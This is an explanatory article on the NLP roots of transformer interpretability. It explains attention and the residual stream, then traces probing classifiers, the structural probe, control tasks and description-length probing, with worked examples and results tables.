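# The NLP roots of transformer interpretability: probing, BERTology and causal mediation analysis

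## What is transformer interpretability, and what would count as inheriting it?

Transformer interpretability is the study of what happens inside transformers, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Engineers decide how such a network learns, but training determines what it learns and stores it as numbers, often billions of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as an attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it act as it does, which goes further than recording its outputs. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, now has a chapter on the subject, about half written as of August 2026.

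Two groups of researchers built most of the interpretability methods. One worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and began in about 2015. The other started with networks that classify images and turned to language models in 2021. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the present field owes to each group, and the answer affects current research as well as credit. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the two communities, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that current researchers often reinvent the older NLP methods and then repeat the older arguments about them, such as whether a correlation inside a model is any evidence about causes.

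### One sentence through a transformer

*Transformers*, an earlier draft chapter of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb must be "are" because its subject is "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before it. Suppose a language model has the first five words and must predict the sixth.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an interactive guide to the language model GPT-2, uses the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". The words in the cabinet sentence are common, so we can treat each as a single token. For every token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the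 token's position. The original 2017 transformer used vectors of 512 numbers.

These vectors then go through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer updates every token's vector, and a token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from a university course on interpretability, presents the hidden states as a grid with a column for each token. Five tokens and twelve layers make sixty hidden states. Nearly every method in this history involves reading or changing these states.

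A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between columns. In the example, the prediction comes from the column for "cabinet", the last token so far, but the grammatical number it needs belongs to "keys", three tokens back. For each token, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value (the technical "key" has nothing to do with the keys in the sentence). It then compares the query of the current token *i* with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*:

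score(*i*, *j*) = (*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original model. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights *αᵢⱼ* that add up to 1, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

headᵢ = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

One more matrix converts this back to the width of the hidden state. If a head at "cabinet" puts most of its weight on "keys", most of what it copies forward comes from "keys", possibly including the fact that the subject is plural. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether any head in a particular model does this. The original transformer had eight heads in each layer, each with its own matrices, so different heads can follow different relations between words.

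The other component, the feed-forward block or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. In the original model it expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 again. Barez and colleagues draw a rough distinction between the two components, in which attention moves information between positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

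Neither component replaces the hidden state. Each adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes

*h′* = *h* + attention(*h*)
new *h* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

so that a hidden state anywhere in the stack equals the token's starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added since. This running sum is the residual stream. Jurafsky and Martin credit that picture to Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who published it in 2021, and they find it clearer than the older description in terms of "residual connections". It matters a good deal for interpretability. Because contributions add up, a researcher can take out what one head wrote, or swap in what the same head wrote for a different sentence, and watch the output.

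After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state for "cabinet" by a final matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. A model that handles agreement will give "are" a higher probability than "is". To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the procedure.

### BERT and GPT

The model just described is of the GPT type, named after the series that OpenAI began in 2018. Its heads can't use later words, because those include the next word, which the model has to predict. BERT, which Google researchers released in the same year, fills in missing words instead. Given "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", its heads can use the words on both sides of the blank. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the training procedure. Training picks 15 per cent of the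 tokens at random. Of those, it replaces 80 per cent with a blank marker and 10 per cent with a random word, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. BERT has to guess the original token in all three cases.

BERT and GPT-style models use the same machinery, including the same formula for an attention head, except that GPT-style models block attention to later words. A technique for reading or altering hidden states in BERT therefore needs little adaptation for a GPT-style model, and the switch between them was no great technical barrier to inheritance. Findings transfer less easily because a BERT hidden state can hold information from both sides of a word. A claim about what it contains at layer 4 may not hold for a model that uses no information from later words.

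NLP researchers had good reasons to begin with BERT. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) recall that BERT and GPT-2 significantly outperformed earlier models and that nobody knew why, which created a demand for methods of looking inside them. BERT's vectors also suited tasks the NLP community already worked on and had plenty of annotated text for, such as labelling parts of speech and parsing sentences. BERT was also small. The original English model had about 100 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, few enough for a researcher to examine one by one.

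But most current work studies GPT-style models, because today's assistants generate text and BERT does not. Some of these models are far larger than BERT. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has 405 billion parameters, roughly four thousand times as many. GPT-2 dates from BERT's period, but its architecture resembles that of GPT-4 and later models, which is partly why Cho and colleagues chose it for their guide. It is also small enough to run in a web browser.

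### Two lines of research

NLP interpretability developed around the computational linguistics conferences. In 2015 Arne Köhn, and separately Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, trained small classifiers on word vectors to find out what information the vectors contained. From 2016 several groups asked similar questions about recurrent networks, the architecture that transformers soon displaced. The first BlackboxNLP workshop met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. By then BERT had set off a wave of studies known as BERTology, mostly from 2019 to 2021. Also in 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues intervened on single neurons and attention heads and measured how much of a changed input's effect on the output passed through each one.

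Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, began the circuits programme on image networks, in a series of articles published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. They explained a network as features (recognisable properties of the input) connected by weights. Olah called this "mechanistic interpretability", a term people now use for almost any study of a model's internals. Several of the team moved to Anthropic, where they extended the programme to transformers in 2021 and described induction heads in 2022. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they raise the probability of "B".

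Saphra and Wiegreffe call the result a historical accident, in which a movement with its own technical aims in computer vision expanded into language without engaging the people already working there. They assign papers to one line or the other by whether the lead authors came in through the ACL community or through the newer one and its neighbours in AI safety. That seems right for a history of communities, but it is less helpful for a history of methods, because a method can cross from one group to the other without the people moving.

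### Four relations between earlier and later work

When a later method looks like an earlier one, four different things may have happened.

Two similar methods may be linked by *documented descent*, in which citations, shared authors or reused code connect them, as when Olah and his collaborators carried their own approach from image networks to language models. The later method may be an *independent reinvention* by people who didn't know of the earlier one. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas hinted at this in 2023 when he announced "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The two methods may have a *common ancestor*. The sparse autoencoders of 2023 (models that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary) and the sparse word vectors that NLP researchers built in 2018 both draw on a tradition of sparse coding that goes back at least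 to 1996. Or the methods may share only *vocabulary and aims*. Yonatan Belinkov wrote of "mechanisms" inside language systems in his 2018 doctoral thesis, two years before Olah's term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared, but Olah has explained that he chose the term to set his work apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision.

We cannot decide between these by resemblance. Anyone with access to a network's hidden states can do little with them except read, compare, delete or overwrite them, so two groups working independently would probably arrive at several of the same procedures and run into the same difficulties. Resemblance can also mislead about which line of research an idea belongs to, because the lines influenced each other before 2021. Mueller and colleagues describe work on image generators as an influence on the first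 interventions in language models. David Bau and colleagues had shown in 2019 that changing particular neurons in an image generator changed recognisable objects in its pictures. An NLP method that looks like the source of a later one may therefore have been influenced by vision research.

An earlier paper can only influence people who come across it, directly or secondhand, so being first is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. There is reason to doubt that many of the newcomers came across the earlier NLP work. Naomi Saphra went through the papers of ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Popular tutorials in mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know about the newer community,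 which until mid-2023 published mostly on blogs and forums or talked on Discord and Slack.

Coming first is also not enough to establish inheritance. In their 1986 analysis of backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams inspected each weight and activation of a small network to see whether it had learned a sensible rule. Mueller and colleagues think this was arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability. If being first were enough, all later work would descend from that paper, and we could not ask whether it inherited more from NLP or from vision.

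Citations are better evidence, but they can mislead too. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, wrote a popular guide that credited activation patching (replacing an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run, and measuring the change in output) to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, Vig's group and another around Atticus Geiger had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. A reader of the guide could take up the method without ever hearing of either group. That would still be inheritance if ROME had drawn on their work, which we can only establish from what its authors read and acknowledged. A citation can also suggest influence where there was none, since authors sometimes add one after the work is finished, out of courtesy or because a reviewer insisted. A statement that they applied or extended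 an earlier method is stronger evidence than an entry in a bibliography.

It is often better to trace the inheritance of individual ideas than of whole papers. The idea that individual attention heads behave predictably has a clear NLP precedent. Olga Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's heads by their characteristic patterns in 2019, so the idea was familiar by 2022. The induction-head work added an account, from the circuits programme, of how one head uses the output of another.

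## What is a probing classifier, and what did early probes find?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the hidden states of a larger model. If a probe can predict from the hidden state for "keys" that the noun is plural, the hidden state contains information about grammatical number in a form that the probe can use. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) tentatively traces the method to two papers from 2015.

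### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether BERT's hidden states distinguish singular nouns from plural ones, and in which layers. The procedure has six steps.

1. Freeze the model, so that training the probe can't alter the hidden states under study.
2. Run several thousand sentences through it and save the hidden state of every noun after every layer.
3. Label each saved vector "singular" or "plural", using human annotation or an automatic tagger.
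4. Pick one layer and train a classifier to predict the labels from that layer's vectors. It gets no other information, not even the word itself.
5. Test the classifier on sentences held back from training, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the commoner label.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other layers and compare the scores.

A probe's accuracy depends on the type of probe and the labelled text as well as the model. Belinkov remarks that it is hard to know whether a score of, say, 87.8 is high or low without a comparison.

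The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each label from a hidden state *h* and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(label | *h*) = softmax(*W h* + *b*)

*W* is a matrix with one row per label, and *b* is a list of offsets. Training looks for the *W* and *b* that minimise the average cross-entropy over *N* labelled examples,

*L*(*W*, *b*) = −(1/*N*) Σₙ log *p*(*zₙ* | *hₙ*)

where *zₙ* is the correct label of example *n*. This loss is large when the probe gives correct labels a low probability. It is also convex, which means that it has no false minima for training to get stuck in.

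With two labels, the formula reduces to *p*(plural) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where the score *s* is *w* · *h* + *b*. As a small example, suppose the hidden states have only two numbers, (1.5, 0.5) for "keys" and (−0.5, 1) for "cabinet". Before training, *w* and *b* are zero, so both words get a 0.5 probability of being plural, and the loss is 0.69. The gradient for *w* is the average of (*p* − *z*)*h*, with *z* = 1 for plural and 0 for singular, which is (−0.5, 0.125). Subtracting four times this gradient gives *w* = (2, −0.5), while *b* stays at zero because the two errors cancel. "Keys" now scores 2.75, a probability of 0.94, and "cabinet" scores −1.5, a probability of 0.18, so the loss falls to 0.13.

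The probe now gets both training words right, but it may still fail on new ones. If the test words are "doors" at (1, −1) and "table" at (0.5, 1), they score 2.5 and 0.5, so the probe classifies both as plural. Only "doors" is correct, so the probe does no better than guessing. Real studies use tens of thousands of examples or more, and hidden states with hundreds of dimensions.

The procedure has hardly changed since. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities, describes a linear probe placed after each layer of a large language model to predict a property such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

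### Recurrent networks before probing

In 1991 Jeffrey Elman studied a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward as it reads. As Barez and colleagues recount, he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to follow the hidden state's path through a sentence. One direction separated singular subjects from plural ones. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues inspected the units of larger recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

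Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, called such visualisations "often qualitative in nature and somewhat anecdotal". They cited Elman as part of this older line of work and offered classifiers as a way to make it quantitative. So probing has documented roots in the recurrent-network studies, although it replaced their main technique.

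Transformer interpretability also has roots in studies of how networks behave. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg (2016) tested LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain, on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The network read a sentence up to the verb and had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. An LSTM trained specifically for this task made errors in less than 1 per cent of cases, but it did worse when a noun of the other number came between subject and verb. Networks trained only to predict the next word made many more of these errors.

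Linzen and colleagues could infer from a network's correct answers that it had kept track of the subject, or of something that usually gave the same answer. Finding where the network kept that information required examining its hidden states. Linzen's co-author Goldberg also co-wrote one of the first papers to probe whole sentences.

### Grammar and geography in word vectors

The first probes used word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) wanted to learn more about these vectors than whether they improved a parser. He trained linear classifiers on vectors from six algorithms in seven languages to predict each word's part of speech, gender, case, number, tense and role in the sentence.

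Köhn compared each score with a lower reference point, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and an upper one, the accuracy of giving each word its own most frequent label. The upper one reflects the fact that each word has a single fixed vector, so a probe can't distinguish a present-tense "put" from a past-tense one. The better vectors came close to the upper reference point on every task. With vectors from the popular skip-gram algorithm, the probe identified 94.4 per cent of parts of speech. Mohit Bansal and colleagues had earlier sorted skip-gram vectors into 1,000 clusters and matched each cluster to a part of speech, with at most 85.8 per cent accuracy. Köhn suspected that the clustering had lost information.

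He also concluded that a linear probe that identifies nouns accurately has found a single convex region containing most of the nouns and little else. If a linear classifier assigns two points to the same class, it must assign every point on the line between them to that class too, because the scores at an intermediate point are weighted averages of the scores at the two ends. A more flexible classifier could reach the same accuracy even if the nouns were scattered throughout the space.

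At the same conference, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, looked for facts about the world in distributional vectors. They trained a logistic regression on vectors for countries, from a set of 260, to predict entries in the database FreeBase, such as a country's continent, location or fertility rate. They then tested it on countries left out of training. On yes-or-no attributes it was right 90 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the majority guess and 96 per cent for a model given the FreeBase entries themselves as input. The regression therefore made almost 30 per cent fewer errors than the majority guess.

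Their regression predicted international calling codes well, but it did slightly worse than guessing the average on the numeric country codes assigned by the standards body ISO. Calling codes follow geography (most of those beginning with 2 belong to African countries), while ISO codes roughly follow the alphabet. The vectors probably held a country's location, and the regression learned to convert it into a calling code. A probe can use anything that correlates with its labels, so its success does not mean that the vectors represent the property the labels describe.

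### Translation systems and sentence vectors

In 2016 researchers began to probe what networks computed from word vectors, starting with machine translation. A neural translation system of the time had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produced the translation. These systems learned only from sentences paired with their translations, whereas older systems often had grammar built in.

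In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight (2016) measured how much grammar a translation system's encoder had learned. Using the vector that an English–French system computed for a sentence, their classifier could tell active sentences from passive ones 92.8 per cent of the time. Always guessing "active" would have scored 82.8 per cent. With vectors from a network trained only to copy its English input, accuracy was 82.7 per cent, so learning to translate seems to explain the higher accuracy.

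Belinkov and colleagues extended this approach to languages with rich word forms, such as Arabic and Czech, and to individual layers. Their translation models had two recurrent layers with 500 dimensions each. The probe was a small network with one hidden layer, and a linear probe gave lower scores but similar trends.

They found that parts of speech could be predicted more accurately from the first layer than from the second layer or the input word vectors. Yet adding the second layer improved the translations. They suggested that lower layers mainly represent the structure of words and higher layers mainly represent meaning. This was a guess, since the model had only two layers, but it set a pattern for the layer-by-layer studies of BERT.

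They used the same method to compare model designs. Models that built their word vectors from characters did much better than models that treated each word as a unit. In an Arabic–Hebrew system, the advantage in tagging parts of speech was 14.3 percentage points overall and 37.6 points for words absent from the training data. This makes sense because Arabic marks definiteness and plurals with prefixes and suffixes that a character model can recognise in a new word. The researchers also trained a network to copy Arabic sentences, as Shi's group had done with English. It copied almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for tagging than those of the translation systems.

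In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed vectors that each represented a whole sentence. They tried to recover how many words the sentence had, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. Some of the vectors came from an LSTM trained to encode a sentence and then reproduce it. The others were plain averages of word vectors.

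Probes on the LSTM vectors scored 82 to 87 per cent on sentence length (in eight bands) and up to 91 per cent on word order. More surprisingly, probes on averaged word vectors scored 45 to 65 per cent on length, though averaging would seem to remove any trace of the number of words. Always guessing the most common band scores 20. Adi and colleagues first suspected that certain words were typical of long sentences, but accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one. The better explanation was that an average over more vectors tends to lie closer to zero, so its magnitude indicates how long the sentence is.

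A probe using averaged word vectors also scored 70 per cent at telling which of two words came first in a sentence, against 50 for guessing, although averaging discards word order. Adi and colleagues attributed this to regularities of English, in which some words usually come before others. The probe received the vectors of the two words along with the sentence vector, so it could use these regularities without getting any information about order from the sentence vector.

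Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) turned these experiments into a standard test in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They published ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. The tasks covered properties such as sentence length, parse tree depth, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They put much of their effort into removing shortcuts. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so they chose sentences in which length and depth were uncorrelated. In the tense and number tasks, no target verb or noun appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words.

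Conneau and colleagues could not remove every shortcut. Averaged word vectors still did very well on tense. They found that in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could get the answer without knowing which verb was the main one. The corresponding figure for whether the subject was singular or plural was 75.9 per cent.

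Dieuwke Hupkes, Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema (2018), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, used probes to decide which procedure a network followed. Their recurrent networks read arithmetic expressions with brackets and produced the result. For 8 − (5 − 2), one possible strategy works out the bracket separately, so its running value is 5 after reading "5" and 3 after reading "2", and it subtracts that 3 from a stored 8 at the closing bracket. Another keeps a single running total and flips signs where necessary, giving 3 after "5" and 5 after "2". Both strategies arrive at 5. The researchers trained diagnostic classifiers, their name for probes, to predict each strategy's intermediate values from the hidden states, and the values of the running total fitted better.

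That is evidence about how a network works as well as what it contains, though it can only distinguish between procedures the researchers have thought of. Hupkes and colleagues preferred simple probes for this purpose because a complex probe might construct features that the network itself never uses.

### A second origin in vision

In October 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio published the same basic method for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a frozen network and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. Unlike the NLP probes, theirs predicted the image's class, which the network itself had learned to predict.

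A layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it can't add information about the image. Yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes did better on later layers. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last. They concluded that a network's job is largely to put information into a convenient form. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing, since it may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

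Whether probe accuracy rises steadily from layer to layer also depends on the label being predicted. An image classifier's last layer has to make the classes easy to separate, so we would expect earlier layers to approach that goal step by step. A translation system isn't trained to output parts of speech, and probes predicted them more accurately from its first layer than from its second.

Alain and Bengio saw probes partly as a tool for engineers. They built a deliberately flawed 128-layer network, with a shortcut that let the signal skip the first half. The network trained successfully and its overall error did not reveal the problem, but probes showed that the first half was doing nothing useful.

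The citations suggest that Alain and Bengio and the NLP researchers developed probing independently, though the first NLP papers, from 2015, came a year earlier. Alain and Bengio's reference list contains none of the NLP probing papers, even in a revised version that discusses work from 2017. They cite as their predecessor a 2011 paper in which Grégoire Montavon and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to transformed features from each layer of an image network. In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues cited Köhn, Shi and Adi but not Alain and Bengio. Belinkov's later review calls the vision work concurrent.

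Within NLP, by contrast, there is documented evidence that later probing studies built on earlier ones. Conneau and colleagues credit the approach to Shi's and Adi's groups. Some researchers also carried it from one paper to the next. Marco Baroni worked on both the 2015 study of country vectors and the 2018 study with ten tasks, and Yonatan Belinkov worked on both the 2016 study of sentence vectors and the translation study. The links are incomplete, though, since Adi and colleagues discuss earlier analyses of word vectors without mentioning Köhn or Gupta.

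Allyson Ettinger and colleagues used "probing" in the title of an NLP workshop paper in August 2016, two months before Alain and Bengio wrote of "probes". Later researchers drew on both lines of work. Barez and colleagues list the NLP papers and Alain and Bengio together as the works that popularised the method, while *LPASS* uses the term "linear classifier probes", as in Alain and Bengio's title. A linear probe on a current language model could come from either line. The practice of probing for properties that the model never had to output, such as tense or number, owes more to NLP, since Alain and Bengio mentioned the possibility but did not try it.

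### The structural probe

All these probes predicted a label or a number. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to recover an entire parse tree. A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", one common style of parse links "cabinet" to "to", "to" to "keys" and "keys" to "are". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cabinet" is next to "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is one link away.

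Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map *B* that would turn hidden states into points whose squared distances match these tree distances:

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²

For each sentence, training sums the absolute differences between this quantity and the true tree distance over all pairs of words, then divides by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences don't dominate. It adjusts a single *B* to minimize the total over all sentences.

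Squared distance suits trees because it can equal the number of links between any two words. This works if each link has its own dimension and each word is placed one unit along the dimension of every link between it and a chosen starting word. If "keys" is the starting word, at (0, 0, 0), then "to" is at (1, 0, 0), "cabinet" at (1, 1, 0) and "are" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from "cabinet" to "are" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and they are three links apart. Ordinary distances can't match the number of links in most trees. If a word has three neighbours, each is one link from it and two links from the others, so the word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of them, which is impossible.

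To recover a tree for a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning predicted the distance between every pair of words and took the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They scored this tree by the share of links it had in common with the human parse, ignoring direction. A second probe used the squared length of *Bh* to predict how deep each word is in the tree, and so identify the word at the top.

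They tested the method on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text, using hidden states from BERT and from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 77.0% |
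| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

*B* projected BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional hidden states into a smaller space, and accuracy stopped improving once that space had between 64 and 128 dimensions. So the information about the tree, or whatever the probe used instead, occupied a small part of the original space.

The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative comparison. It mixes information from neighbouring words at random and has learned nothing about grammar, yet a probe recovered almost 60 per cent of the links from it. Hewitt and Manning's case for syntax in BERT therefore rests on the further 20 percentage points or so that the probe recovered only from trained hidden states.

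## Does a successful probe show that the model uses the information?

A successful probe does not by itself show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe may have learned the task from its own training data, or picked up information that any network would carry over from the sentence. Even information that is in a hidden state may not affect what the model does next. NLP researchers investigated these possibilities between 2018 and 2021, and several of their checks are still in use on current models.

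### Untrained networks

Hewitt and Manning's surprisingly good result with an untrained recurrent layer had a precedent from the year before. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared how much grammar recurrent networks learn from different training tasks. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on the same text to predict words, translate into German, predict the sentences before and after, or reproduce the input. They then trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 detailed labels that almost determine how a sentence parses. The probes did best on the language models, even when those models had seen far less text than the others.

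Zhang and Bowman also probed an untrained LSTM with random weights. It scored only 3 percentage points below the best language model on parts of speech, and 8 points below it on supertags.

An untrained LSTM's random weights scramble the words of a sentence but do not discard them. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probe, with its 1,000 hidden units and tens of thousands of labelled sentences, learned to recognise a word's scrambled neighbours and memorised which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they cut the probe's training data to 1 per cent. Part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 2 points for the best trained model, but for the untrained LSTM it fell below the accuracy of giving each word its most common tag. When they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, the untrained LSTM gave better results than any trained one.

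So the trained networks contained some information about grammar that the untrained one lacked. But a single accuracy score can't show how much training added, because the gap was 3 points with all the data and much wider with 1 per cent of it.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution more directly. A control task uses the same sentences and the same set of labels as the real task, but assigns the labels arbitrarily. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. "Keys" might always have tag 12 and "cabinet" tag 31. A probe can get these right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag, and for words missing from its training data it has to guess. They then defined

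selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several probes on the first recurrent layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

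Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 on the random ones. The probe evidently used most of the extra capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task, so the usual probes were much larger than they needed to be. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of restraining a probe, but it did not reliably help.

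The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear one usually got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was combining the final "s" with separate signs of a proper name to make a distinction that ELMo may not encode. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

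Selectivity can change which layer looks better. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The identity of a word may be easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and knowing the word makes its part of speech much easier to predict. On an untrained layer, accuracy was 96.3 per cent, nearly as high as on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6.

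The choice of probe is less clear when accuracy and selectivity conflict. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, the simplest probe got 89.0 per cent right with a selectivity of 6.6, and a probe with two hidden layers got 93.9 per cent right with a selectivity of 1.9. Some of the extra accuracy may reflect real syntactic information that a simple probe can't extract. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might reasonably choose the larger probe here.

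In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks could fit random labels. Hewitt and Liang cited that work but assigned a random label to each distinct word instead of each example, so that there was a consistent rule to memorise.

Their method has carried over to current models with little change. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explicitly follows it with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The study measures selectivity in AUROC, the probability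 that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. With shuffled labels as the control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the study focused on, averaging 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

### Description length

Selectivity still varies with the choice of probe and its settings. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring, in bits, how much effort it takes to get the labels from the hidden states.

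Suppose Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. If the hidden states reveal the labels in some regular way, she can use a probe to compress the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, so a label it predicts correctly with high probability takes almost none. But Bob needs the same probe, and sending him its weights would take bits too.

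The *online code* avoids sending the weights. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels uncompressed. She and Bob now have the same labelled examples, so each can train an identical probe on them, and she uses it to compress the next block. Both then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on through *S* blocks. With *K* possible labels, the total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *pᵢ*(*Yᵢ₊₁* | *Hᵢ₊₁*)

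where *i* runs from 1 to *S* − 1, *pᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks, and *Yᵢ₊₁* and *Hᵢ₊₁* are the labels and hidden states of the next block.

Suppose we encode the labels of eight nouns, each singular or plural. The first two labels take 1 bit each. If a probe trained on those two gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, they take 0.32 bits each. If the probe, retrained on all four, gives each of the last four correct labels a probability of 0.95, they take 0.07 bits each. The total is about 2.9 bits, compared with 8 bits uncompressed. A probe that needed far more examples to find the pattern would produce a longer message, even if it ended up just as accurate.

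Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using description length. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, their probe was misleadingly more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent). The description length, however, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. On the first recurrent layer, the figures were 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten probe settings on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

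A second method, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that don't shorten the total code. The pruned probes had 33 to 75 units in each of their later layers for real tags, and 137 to 481 for random ones. These results agreed with those of the online code. Both codes measure the probe's effort, which two earlier fixes had limited indirectly. Zhang and Bowman had exposed the weakness of an untrained network by giving the probe less data, and Hewitt and Liang had improved selectivity by making the probe smaller.

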